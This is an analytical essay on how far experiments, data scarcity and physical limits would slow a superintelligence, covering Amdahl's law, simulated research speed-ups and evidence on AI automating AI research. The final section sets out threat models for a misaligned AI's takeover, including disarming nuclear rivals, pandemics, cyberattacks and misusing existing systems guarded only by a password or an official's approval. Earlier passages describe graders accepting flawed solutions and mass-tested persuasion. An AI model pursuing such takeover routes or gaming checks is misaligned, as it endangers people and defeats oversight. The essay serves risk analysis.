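The main reply to the argument from unpredictability is that influencing many people does not require predicting each person's life. Suppose that one message persuades 50 percent of its readers and another persuades 51 percent. This difference barely helps to predict how any one reader will respond. But someone who shows each message to about 13,500 randomly chosen people and picks whichever does better will pick the more persuasive one 95 percent of the time. A service with a million users spread evenly over the day could collect those 27,000 responses in about 40 minutes and then test a new pair of messages, applying feedback control to a population.

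The survey data modestly support the idea that chance variation partly cancels out when answers are combined. Cantrell and colleagues found a median R² of 0.06 for scales, which combine several answers into one measure, and 0.02 for other outcomes. But averaging does not remove an error that everyone shares, such as the effect of a sudden scandal on a whole electorate.

How much a persuader can improve messages by testing them depends partly on how quickly the right kind of feedback arrives. A persuader learns within minutes whether people click on a message or say they agree with it, but may wait years to learn whether it changed how they vote. The messages that get the most clicks may not be the ones that change votes. Rivals can also run the same tests, and a gain of one percentage point changes the result only in a close election.

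Average effects are less useful when a plan needs the cooperation of one particular person, such as the only official who holds a key. If any one of a thousand people could help, and each has a 0.5 percent chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one agrees is above 99 percent. But someone who approached all thousand would get 995 refusals on average, and anyone who refused could report the attempt.

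## Experiments as the slow step in science

How fast a superintelligence could develop new medicines, materials or weapons depends partly on how many slow experiments it would need and how far it could shorten them. An online test can show within an hour which of two messages is more persuasive, because readers respond at once. Finding out whether a drug slows dementia requires following patients for years, because existing records don't contain the answer and the disease progresses slowly.

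### Why new measurements take time

Researchers need a new measurement when rival explanations fit all the existing data. Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, gives the Higgs boson as an example in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026). Theorists predicted this particle in 1964, but physicists detected it only in 2012, after building a collider powerful enough to produce it.

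In biology, much of the wait comes from growth. A laboratory that starts with one cell and needs a million has to wait for 20 doublings. The gut bacterium *E. coli* can divide every 20 minutes, so this takes about seven hours. The bacterium that causes tuberculosis divides about every 20 hours, so it needs about 17 days. Making advanced chips is also slow, because each silicon wafer has to go through hundreds of steps that take around three months in total.

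The table combines rough times from Luuk and from *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic.

| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Growing cells, or waiting for a chemical reaction | Days to weeks |
| Making a new drug molecule | Days to weeks |
| Testing whether it is toxic | Weeks to months |
| Animal experiments | Months or more |
| Clinical trials | Years |
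| Studies of long-term outcomes | Decades |

Waiting times for experiments add up when each result determines what to test next. Ten one-month experiments can run at the same time and finish in a month, but they take ten months if each depends on the result of the one before.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

The marginal return on something is the extra output from one more unit of it, which depends on what else is in short supply. In Amodei's example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei proposes applying this idea to intelligence by asking how much being smarter helps with a particular task and over what period. Five things could run short when intelligence is plentiful.

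| Limiting factor | Example from the essay |
|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals develop at a fixed speed, and experiments often have to follow one another |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories but too little collider data to choose between them |
| Intrinsic complexity | Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead |
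| Constraints from humans | Laws on clinical trials, people's habits and the behaviour of governments |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit takes some energy |

Amodei argues that the limiting factors matter most at first, and that a superintelligence can later get round some of them, for example by replacing an animal experiment with a test on cells in a dish, or by building a bigger collider. He rejects both the view that a superintelligence would transform the world within days and the view that it would add very little.

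For biology, Amodei guesses that millions of copies of an AI system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in that time, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one. Both would mean a speed-up of at least a hundredfold, but one year is too short for several rounds of experiments that depend on each other. In ten years, many lines of research could run in parallel and each finish all its rounds.

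Amodei bases this guess on his view that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way of measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of progress in biology. The same few researchers often make these discoveries, which suggests they depend more on skill than luck. Some also came later than they could have. For example, biologists have known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

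Better thinking could have saved only part of those 25 years. Researchers noticed the repeated sequences in bacterial DNA in 1987. In 2005 several groups compared them with the genomes of viruses and proposed that they were a defence against infection. A faster reader might have inferred this as soon as the viral genomes were available. But researchers needed an experiment to confirm the idea in 2007, and more laboratory work to find out how the system cuts DNA. The history supports Amodei's view that intelligence has high returns in biology, but it is too mixed to support a figure such as tenfold.

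### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation helps only in proportion to the time that part takes. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Suppose a research project takes ten years, three of thinking and seven of experiments, and the two never overlap. Thinking 100 times faster shortens the three years to 11 days.

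| Change | Length of project | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking 100 times faster | 7.03 years | 1.4 |
| Thinking takes no time at all | 7 years | 1.4 |
| Half the experiments, thinking at the old speed | 6.5 years | 1.5 |
| Thinking 100 times faster, half the experiments | 3.53 years | 2.8 |
| Thinking 100 times faster, a tenth of the experiments | 0.73 years | 13.7 |

Halving the experiments helps more than thinking 100 times faster, and speeding up thinking beyond that saves at most another 11 days. Faster thinking would also have done little to speed up Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine. Moderna settled on the design two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and the US authorised the vaccine that December, so designing it instantly would have saved two days out of eleven months.

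The calculation has a weakness as an argument about superintelligence, because Amdahl's law treats the list of experiments as fixed, and choosing the experiments is part of the thinking. A better thinker might find a plan with fewer or shorter experiments, which would move the project to a lower row of the table.

The share of physical work also differs greatly between fields. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) includes an economic model of research in which present AI abilities roughly double output in statistics and computer science. If AI did every step that isn't physical, output in those fields would rise up to 16-fold. By Amdahl's law, a 16-fold ceiling means that physical steps take about 6 percent of the time. Laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry. Anthropic presents these figures as scenarios that depend on the model's assumptions, not as forecasts.

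### Luuk's limit on the value of choosing well

Luuk asks how much faster a superintelligence could make discoveries if it were better at choosing what to test but each test took as long as before. In Luuk's model, a researcher picks the best available hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks one at random. If a fraction r of all the candidates are productive, the chance that the next test is productive is

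β + (1 − β) × r

Luuk sets β at 0.1 for an ordinary researcher and 0.9 for a superintelligent one. If 5 percent of the candidates are productive, the ordinary researcher has a 14.5 percent chance of choosing a productive one and the superintelligence has a 90.5 percent chance, so the superintelligence makes discoveries 6.2 times as fast. If half the candidates are productive, it is only 1.7 times as fast, because even a careless choice often succeeds. As productive ideas become very rare, its speed advantage approaches 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or a factor of nine.

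The ceiling of nine comes from two numbers that Luuk chose, so it isn't a measurement of real researchers, but the reasoning behind it is more useful. Someone who chooses tests well can skip the ones that would fail, but still has to run the ones that succeed. If people's tests succeed one time in ten, a perfect chooser running the same kind of test can be up to ten times as fast, or up to a hundred times as fast if people succeed one time in a hundred.

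Luuk also simulated researchers who had to work through a set of hypotheses, some of which they could test only after confirming others. For every real idea, there were nine useless ones. If one unit of time in the simulation is an hour, a test takes one hour in software and 100 hours in a laboratory. In software, the ordinary researcher finished after 90 hours and the superintelligent one after about 10. In the laboratory, where the hypotheses also interacted more, the ordinary researcher took a year and the superintelligent one 41 days.

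Luuk concludes that new physical technology could not be developed fast enough for a takeover within days or weeks, but that purely digital routes could be much quicker. Compulsory approvals also reduced the superintelligence's advantage. When ten of the steps in software required a long wait for permission, its speed fell from 8.6 times that of the ordinary researcher to 2.8 times.

The simulation supports a delay, but also a large advantage. Anyone who finishes a year's work in 41 days will soon be far ahead of rivals, even if each test takes four days. Luuk also holds the length of a test fixed, but grants that better instruments could make later tests much faster. Luuk replies that a new instrument itself needs testing. That is true, but its makers do that testing once, and every later experiment benefits.

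### What scientists report

Scientists who use AI already find that experiments have become a bottleneck. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the US and Britain for *AI in Science*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and they put most of that time back into research. Saving seven hours in a 40-hour week would let them do the same work about 1.2 times as fast.

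Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that 44 percent of respondents had seen their main bottleneck move to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection, over the past two years. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Among those who saved time with AI, 46 percent used more than a quarter of that time to check its output.

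These are the scientists' own estimates, and the survey recruited them through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. A growing backlog means that ideas arrive faster than laboratories can test them. Progress may still continue, because a laboratory that tests the best ten of a thousand ideas may learn more than one that tests ten out of twenty.

Records of how scientists use AI are consistent with the survey. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that AI will speed up fields at different rates, depending on how easily researchers can check a result, with formal subjects first. The mathematical proofs of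 2026, for example, needed no new data. To check a prediction of a protein's function, however, someone must make the protein and test it in a living system.

### Choosing better experiments

When ideas are plentiful, choosing well among them becomes more valuable. At an event covered by R&D World, Annalisa Pawlosky, a scientist on Google's AI co-scientist team, said the constraint is beginning to shift from running experiments to deciding which ones to run.

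Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026) measures this skill on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test designs experiments, which the same coding agent always runs, and then draws conclusions from the results. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each problem by any of 24 recruited experts. Efficiency on the test has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

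If the same gain applied to the ten-year project, the seven years of experiments would shrink to three. If thinking were also 100 times faster, the whole project would go 3.3 times as fast. But the experiments in *TasteVal* run on computers, so they are easy to repeat and their results are easy to read. The test is direct evidence about AI research but only weak evidence about biology, where a good choice may depend on facts about living tissue that nobody has recorded.

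A clever design can also get more information from each test. Suppose that one of 1,000 chemicals kills a certain bacterium. Testing them one by one takes up to 1,000 tests. A chemist could instead give each chemical a ten-digit binary number and prepare ten mixtures, one for each digit. The first mixture contains every chemical whose first digit is 1, the second contains every chemical whose second digit is 1, and so on. A mixture kills the bacterium only if the active chemical has a 1 in that position, so the ten results together give the chemical's number. All ten tests can run at the same time.

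The method fails if the chemicals react with one another or if several of them are active, though testing more mixtures can deal with some of these cases. It suits screening molecules, genes or blood samples, but is far less useful in human trials, where doctors cannot give each patient 500 drugs. Luuk's simulation tests one hypothesis at a time and leaves out such designs, but Luuk expects them to improve results only by a fixed factor.

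### Using data that already exist

Predicting the shapes of proteins is the best-known case in which AI replaced experiments. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, and finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many shapes about as accurately as experiments had measured them, and it has since predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins.

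AlphaFold 2 learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that biologists started in 1971. By 2020 the archive held about 170,000 structures. Repeating those experiments would cost about $17 billion, based on a commonly used estimate of $100,000 per structure. AlphaFold 2 also compares a protein with its relatives in other species. Jumper and colleagues, who described the program in 2021, found that it became much less accurate when it had fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare.

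The success shows how much people had failed to infer from their own measurements, since physicists and chemists had tried for decades to predict proteins' shapes. Such an inference also requires many comparable measurements, and biologists had already determined the shapes of many thousands of proteins and stored the results in the same format.

Predicting how a cell responds to a change in its genes has proved harder. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared seven deep-learning models with very simple rules. One test used data from experiments that raised the activity of 100 genes one at a time and of 124 pairs of genes together. The models learned from all the single changes and half of the pairs, and predicted the other pairs. One simple rule added the two single effects. If raising gene A increases the activity of gene C by 2 units and raising gene B increases it by 1, the rule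 predicts an increase of 3 units when both are raised. All seven models made larger errors than this rule.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also tested whether pretraining a simple model on different kinds of data helped. Measurements of unaltered cells helped very little, while data from other experiments that altered genes helped more. This fits the example of the gene and the disease, where only an intervention could show which caused the other.

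Miller and colleagues (2025) replied that the usual measures of error favour predictions close to the average, and that the trained models beat some simple baselines on better measures. The dispute concerns models from 2025, so it doesn't establish a limit on later ones. But it suggests that biologists have not yet collected data on cells comparable to what the Protein Data Bank provided for proteins.

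Existing publications may hold answers that nobody has put together. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes two AI systems, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, that did in hours the reading and reasoning that usually take a research team weeks or months. Such searches are most useful for finding new uses for existing drugs, which have already passed safety tests. Robin proposed a candidate treatment for dry macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. Finding out whether it works in people still requires a trial, and such trials often last a year or more because the disease advances slowly.

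### Simulation

A simulation can replace an experiment when scientists know the governing equations and can solve them accurately enough. Engineers test most changes to an aircraft wing on a computer before they build anything. The US has maintained its nuclear weapons without a test explosion since 1992, using simulations that it checks against smaller experiments and the records of more than a thousand earlier tests. An AI system that wrote better simulations could save a lot of time in such fields.

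Living things are much harder to simulate, because a cell contains thousands of kinds of interacting molecules and biologists have measured only some of the interactions. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that Claude sped up more than 30 programs for predicting and designing biological molecules about fourfold on average, in under four weeks. But running a program faster doesn't make it more accurate. The same announcement offers laboratory tests for over 5,000 protein designs, because only a test can establish that a designed protein attaches to its target.

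Amodei suggests that better simulations, or better experiments on cells and animals, could reduce the number of attempts needed in human trials. That is plausible if the simulations predict which drugs will fail. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials is approved, so even perfect prediction could only cut the number of drugs in trials to about a tenth. Each successful drug would still need a trial unless regulators accepted the simulation instead.

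### Parallel and automated laboratories

A superintelligence with enough laboratories could run many experiments at once. Luuk argues that this would produce more results per month but would not make any single experiment faster, and that later experiments often depend on earlier results.

Experiments that depend on earlier results can still run in parallel, but this requires many more experiments. Suppose a project has seven rounds of a year each, and each result is a yes or a no that determines the next experiment. A laboratory could run every experiment that might turn out to be necessary at once, with one for the first round, two for the second, four for the third and so on. It would finish in one year instead of seven, but it would need 127 experiments instead of seven. If each round had ten possible results, it would need more than a million.

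Good predictions greatly reduce the number of experiments a researcher must run at the same time to avoid waiting for each result. If the researcher can predict each result correctly nine times out of ten, running only the seven experiments on the predicted path will include all the right ones 53 percent of the time. The first experiment is known, and the other six depend on six correct predictions. Intelligence, money and time can therefore partly replace one another. Running the experiments together fails when one needs the physical product of the one before, such as an animal bred in the previous round.

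Robots can supply some of this capacity, mainly in chemistry and materials science. In 2023 the team running the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that mixes and heats powders around the clock, reported making more than half of nearly 60 target compounds in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the data and concluded that none of the compounds was new, partly because the software the lab used to check its results had misread the X-ray measurements.

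James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford whom Hall interviewed, says that automated laboratories can still do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. The laboratories can also be extremely expensive. A superintelligence might overcome these practical obstacles by designing cheaper and more versatile robots, but it would have to build them first. Even with robots working around the clock, a study of aging in mice would have to wait for the mice to age.

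### Shorter tests and trials

Researchers can sometimes avoid waiting for a slow process by measuring something else. Doctors used to confirm tuberculosis by growing the bacterium in a dish for several weeks. A genetic test can now detect its DNA in about two hours. The same approach works in any field where evidence of the result exists early and someone can build an instrument to detect it.

Clinical trials could become shorter if drugs worked better. Amodei argues that many trials are slow because they have to measure small benefits, and the arithmetic supports this. Suppose that half of untreated patients survive. If a drug raises survival to 55 percent, a trial needs about 2,150 patients in each of two groups to distinguish it from a useless drug, with the same 5 percent chance of error used for the coins. If the drug raises survival to 80 percent, about 50 patients in each group are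 enough. AI may also find patients faster by searching medical records for those who qualify. But a trial that measures survival after five years will still take at least five years.

To avoid that wait, researchers look for an early sign that predicts the final outcome. Trials of HIV drugs, for example, measure the amount of virus in the blood, which changes within weeks, instead of waiting to count deaths. But a drug may improve the sign without helping the patient. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because these predicted sudden death. A large trial then found that two of the drugs more than doubled the death rate.

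Ageing is the hardest case because waiting for people to grow old takes decades. For that reason, Amodei thinks ageing research may most need reliable early signs of ageing. A superintelligence could search stored blood samples from people whose later lives doctors have recorded, and find out which signs predict a long life. Those samples could not show whether a new drug that improves the signs also lengthens life. Tests in short-lived animals would give an early indication, but the first direct evidence in people would have to come from following those who took the drug.

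## Whether AI can become skilled at tasks it has little data on

An AI company can test a change to its own software within hours, so AI research could speed up far more than medicine. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces this idea to the mathematician Irving John Good. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, which would leave human intelligence far behind. Researchers now call this process recursive self-improvement.

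A system that improved itself in this way would have had a huge amount of practice at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check answers immediately. It might have had almost none at diplomacy, warfare, management or laboratory work. People who expect rapid change think it would soon master those too, while sceptics think it would first need years of experience in the world.

### Reed's argument that skill requires practice

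In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) takes a sceptical view, expecting an AI system that improves itself inside a data centre to score higher and higher on tests without becoming much better at the work the tests are meant to measure. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

Much recent progress in AI comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task by trial and error and receives a score. Each task needs an environment, a piece of software that sets the problem and marks the result. At Mechanize, which builds these environments, one engineer spends about a week on each, and each is meant to correct a single weakness in a leading model. Reed infers that skills carry over poorly from one task to another, since otherwise companies would not have to correct weaknesses one at a time.

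Reed argues that the data AI would need to learn most jobs don't exist. Coding is unusual because programmers put billions of lines of finished work on the internet. People in other jobs have left mostly descriptions and advice, and learning from those is like learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, teaching models to code would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and thinks most other skills are in that position now. Learning more efficiently would not help when there are no examples to learn from, even if a model could learn a thousand times more from each one.

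The multiplication is right, but the amount of relevant data is rarely zero. Someone negotiating with an armed group for the first time draws on other negotiations, history and general knowledge of people. A better learner could use more of this, but it could not recover anything that left no trace in the records. The scarcity Reed describes is real and affects some jobs much more than others.

### Sample efficiency

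Sample efficiency is how much skill a learner gains from a given amount of data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* estimates that a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, many orders of magnitude less than the self-driving car company Waymo needed. The table adds two other skills. The human figures are rough.

| Skill | Person | AI system | Ratio |
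|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 km (20 hours at 50 km/h) | Over 30 million km on public roads before Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020 | 30,000 |
| Chess | 110,000 games (ten a day for 30 years) | 44 million games that AlphaZero played against itself in nine hours | 400 |
| Language | 100 million words heard or read by the early teens | About 11 trillion words of training text for Llama 3, a Meta model from 2024 | 110,000 |

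These comparisons somewhat exaggerate the gap between people and machines. A teenager has already spent sixteen years learning to see, move and guess what other people will do. Waymo used many of its kilometres to check that its cars were safe, and Llama 3 learned several languages and a vast range of subjects. But the gap would still be large if these ratios were a tenth of the size.

Learning efficiency matters most for tasks with some data, but not much. Suppose a model needs five million recorded negotiations to become a good negotiator. If it learned 100,000 times more efficiently, it would need only 50, which a foreign ministry might have in its files.

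Nobody knows how fast the gap is closing. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen at least threefold a year, but that figure doesn't measure how many examples are needed. Reed attributes most of the gain to better data. Trained models can also learn some tasks from a few examples in their input, without retraining. This in-context learning needs far fewer examples than training from scratch, but it still has large weaknesses.

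### Forethought's four bottlenecks

The most detailed reply to the sceptics is *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought. It examines four ways a lack of data might prevent a "software intelligence explosion" or limit its effects. In such an explosion, AI systems in a data centre improve AI software faster and faster while the supply of chips grows only slowly.

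Forethought accepts that, with present methods, AI would need millions of examples to learn every job. It expects the AI researchers to invent a method that learns at least as efficiently as people do before they collect data on other jobs. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, the recordings would contain about 300 years of experience for each job.

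Recordings totaling 4,000 months would cover about 333 years of work, so a problem that comes up once in ten years for any one worker would appear about 33 times. But no recording would be longer than four months, so none would show whether a decision turned out well five years later.

Companies may also refuse to share such data, because it often gives them an advantage over competitors. Forethought thinks AI companies could pay the owners more than the data earns them, or train a separate model that only the owner may use. It guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most of the work within a year of the explosion.

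One objection to an intelligence explosion is that training data cannot keep growing exponentially. Forethought replies that software progress means getting the same ability from less computation and less data, and that researchers can use the same data in many experiments. It concedes that some improvements work well only in larger training runs, and that if progress halved without them, the explosion might never start. Forethought classes this as a shortage of computing power, but it is just as much of an obstacle.

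**Human experts cannot supply data of superhuman quality.** AI companies now pay experts to demonstrate their work. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models. Once AI is better than the experts, it will have to produce its own examples, by thinking for longer or by practising on harder problems. Forethought expects this to work because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. That is usually true in mathematics and software, but much less true of a peace treaty, because it may take decades to learn whether the treaty works.

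Models learned today's AI techniques from millions of posts, tutorials and programs that people wrote. A technique that AI invents has no such literature, so a model that matches human researchers on existing techniques may fall behind them on the new one. Forethought calls this the paradigm tax. AI can make up for the gap by writing the missing material itself, which takes some time and computing power.

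Forethought argues that the last two problems slow every step of progress by about the same factor, so each step can still be faster than the one before. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for a case where each step would take 70 percent as long as the previous one if data were plentiful.

| Step | Months with plentiful data | Months if every step takes 50% longer | Months if the delay factor itself grows by 50% at each step |
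|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 12.6 | 18.9 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 8.8 | 19.8 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 6.2 | 20.8 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 21.9 |

Progress in the third column is slower but still accelerates, while progress in the last column slows down. Forethought gives a reason to expect a constant factor, which is that every new technique is equally undocumented when it first appears. It has no measurements of the factor, however, and the factor would grow if later techniques were harder to explain or check than earlier ones.

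Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the intelligence explosion take more than twice as long. It is less confident about the period before the explosion, and accepts that a lack of data on skills such as research judgement might significantly delay the automation of AI research. Reed told Transformer that such delays would add up to several years.

### Transfer between tasks

A learning method can transfer to tasks it was not developed for. The method that trained AlphaZero worked for both chess and Go, although a network trained only on chess cannot play Go. A network design that engineers developed for text also works for images, sound and robot control. The human ability to learn evolved among hunters, and it also lets people do theoretical physics. Forethought concludes that a learning method developed on digital tasks would probably work on physical and social ones too.

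The examples support that conclusion, but they don't show that an AI would need less practice. AlphaZero still learned Go from millions of games. It could generate them because Go, like Stratego, has exact rules, which diplomacy lacks.

Forethought proposes to measure transfer directly. Researchers would develop a method on coding and mathematics, then test it on unfamiliar tasks, such as an online game, accounting software or a government's outdated computer system, and on a few real jobs. Reed doubts that researchers could identify the best method without a wide range of real problems. Digital tasks are alike in that one can usually restart them and try again with little loss. A method that depended on restarting might pass every digital test and fail in a war, so the few real jobs would be the most informative part of Forethought's plan.

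### Simulated practice

Genewein and colleagues think AI companies may overcome a shortage of good data fairly smoothly by letting models practise in simulations and in the real world. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes Google's Gemini 4 Argon model controlling a four-legged robot with an arm. To learn to press a rubbish bin's pedal and throw away a can, the model builds a simulated copy of the bin and practises on it. This works because the physics of a bin is well understood, and testing on a real bin soon shows whether the copy was accurate.

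Simulated practice fails when the simulation rewards the wrong thing. Reed cites evidence from SWE-Bench, a test based on real software problems, that human maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted, even though software is unusually easy to check. Sceptics argue that simulating messier work is circular, because a model would already need to understand the work to simulate it.

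Reed also borrows an argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek. What customers want becomes known only through what they buy, so before a product goes on sale the data do not exist anywhere and no simulator can include them. This argument is convincing when applied to demand for a particular product, but weaker when applied to skill. Airlines train pilots in simulators that do not reproduce the exact storms the pilots will later meet. Similarly, an AI negotiator could practise against thousands of simulated opponents with different aims, and learn how to find out what a new one wants. The practice would help only if real opponents resembled some of the simulated ones.

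Self-driving cars show how long the last stage can take. In a case study cited by Transformer, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the cars have taken decades to develop, while AlphaZero mastered chess in hours. Safety concerns limited how quickly engineers could put each version on the road and learn from it.

### Learning on the job

A superintelligence might need little practice in advance if it could learn quickly on the job. Many copies could do the same job and share what they learned faster than human workers can. Forethought expects AI to learn highly specialised jobs by following the person who does them, as an apprentice would.

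Sharing lessons between copies of an AI works best when results come quickly. Suppose 1,000 copies each manage a project whose outcome is known after six months. In three years they see 6,000 outcomes, far more than any manager sees in a lifetime, but they have only six chances to apply the lessons to a new round of projects. Copies also cannot replay a unique event such as a particular war. And if each employer insists on its own private model, the copies at different companies cannot share what they learn.

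Reed therefore advises companies and governments that those holding detailed records of real work have more bargaining power than they realise, and that AI companies may decide to run whole businesses themselves to get the data.

### Evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research

AI companies have begun to publish evidence on the first stage of the process, the automation of their own research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though AI was automating some components while people remained involved.

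Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, sounded more enthusiastic a few weeks later. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) summarises his interview with the Financial Times, which was published on November 29. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and in how quickly they were released. Four came out between October 13 and November 18. AI now helps to design models, generate training data and find errors. According to *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (Radar Digital, 2026), Kavukcuoglu also said that AI agents control part of the computing power for developing future models and use it to run experiments, but that a complete loop without people is still far off.

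The two accounts are compatible. By Amdahl's law, AI can help with many parts of research without making the whole much faster. Kavukcuoglu also used "self-improvement" to mean any help AI gives in building its successors, a much lower standard than the October report's. Google has not disclosed how much of the gain came from automation, so the interview is weak evidence of a change since October.

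Anthropic may be further along. Salvaggio describes an assessment of the company by the evaluation group METR, which estimated that benchmark scores improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic commissioned the assessment and redacted the most useful evidence, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. The estimate also relies on benchmark scores, the kind of measure that Reed expects to become misleading.

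None of this evidence settles the dispute about other skills. Reed accepts that AI may automate AI research and denies only that it would then quickly master everything else.

### What each side should expect to see

The same facts can fit both views. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on a July 2025 expert workshop, gives an example. Some observers took the growing use of AI in AI research as a sign that full automation was coming, while others saw only a further step in the use of software tools. The two arguments about data, however, imply some different observations.

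| What to watch | If Forethought is right | If Reed is right |
|---|---|---|
| Real examples a model needs to learn an unfamiliar job | Fall towards the human number once AI does most AI research | Stay high, even as AI research speeds up |
| Cost of expert recordings and practice environments | Falls for each new skill | Stays high for each new skill |
| Test scores and results for customers | Rise together | Drift apart |
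| Leaders outside coding and mathematics | Companies with the best automated research | Companies with the most access to real work |

Current data costs do not support either side. AI companies have raised their spending on outside data to billions of dollars a year. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments, told Transformer that a shortage of human experts severely limits how fast it can make them. Forethought expects this too, because it predicts that AI will still learn inefficiently when it first matches human researchers. It defines that point as when a company would make as much progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers.

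Those who expect a fast explosion think AI could then begin to transform the world within months, while sceptics think it may take five years, 20, or longer. An earlier sign of who is right would be how many real examples successive models need to learn jobs missing from their training data. Reed's argument would be seriously weakened if that number fell a hundredfold while the models trained only on digital tasks, and Forethought's would be if it hardly changed as AI took over more of the research.

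## What the limits change in scenarios of catastrophe

A limit on what a superintelligence can observe makes people safer only if a catastrophe requires the missing observation. An attacker who wants to disarm a nuclear power has to know where its submarines are, and skill at mathematics or coding does not replace that knowledge. Other catastrophes require almost no hidden information. A Lawfare review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, identifies three questions the book leaves open, including whether a misaligned AI (one with aims its makers did not intend) would succeed in overthrowing humanity. The answer probably depends on the threat model.

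### Five threat models

| Threat model | Information it needs | Main limit | Ways round the limit | Effect of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover with new physical technology | How untried machines or materials behave once someone builds them | Experiments take time | Simulation, parallel tests, or a plan that uses existing technology | Delays it, probably by months or years |
| Disarming a nuclear rival | The location of nearly every weapon that could retaliate, at the same moment | Weak signals and deliberate concealment | Many cheap sensors, missile defences, attacks on communications | Probably prevents it, unless one state gains a lead of many years |
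| Engineered pandemic | How an altered pathogen would behave in people | Living things are slow to test and hard to simulate | Existing knowledge, or accepting an uncertain result | Delays it by an unknown amount |
| Large-scale cyberattack | Flaws in software and details of the target's systems | Some details of each network are private | Fast tests on copies of the software | Hardly affects it |
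| Gradual transfer of power to AI systems | Mostly what people supply as they delegate work | No tight limit | Learning from feedback, and patience | Hardly affects it |

The last column gives rough judgements. Luuk's conditions for a fast catastrophe, one that takes minutes to a couple of weeks, help to explain them. A superintelligence must exist, have or quickly acquire the knowledge it needs, turn that knowledge into control of something dangerous, and misuse that control. Missing data can prevent the second condition from being met, but only if the plan needs new knowledge. If dangerous machinery already exists and only a password or an official's approval protects it, the plan may need no discovery. A superintelligence that cannot wait for a new technology could therefore look for existing technology to misuse.

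Nobody has a good estimate of how long the delay in the first row would be. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* proposes a way to get one. Researchers would pick a specific technology, state how many AI workers there are and what equipment they control, and estimate how long development would take. Epoch AI says almost nobody does this.

Gaps in biological knowledge are a bigger obstacle to causing human extinction with a pandemic than to killing millions of people with one. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, studied how AI could cause human extinction with two colleagues and describes the results in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). The team judged extinction through disease plausible but extremely hard to bring about, mainly because some communities would isolate themselves. Even a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave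 more than 800,000 alive. A lesser catastrophe requires much less knowledge. The influenza pandemic of 1918, which nobody designed, killed tens of millions of people.

A cyberattack faces fewer delays, because an attacker can test it thousands of times on a copy of the target's software. The attacker may not know how a company's network is arranged, but can often find out by probing it, at some risk of setting off an alarm. The flaws that AI found in widely used cryptography in 2026 suggest that even well-studied systems contain weaknesses.

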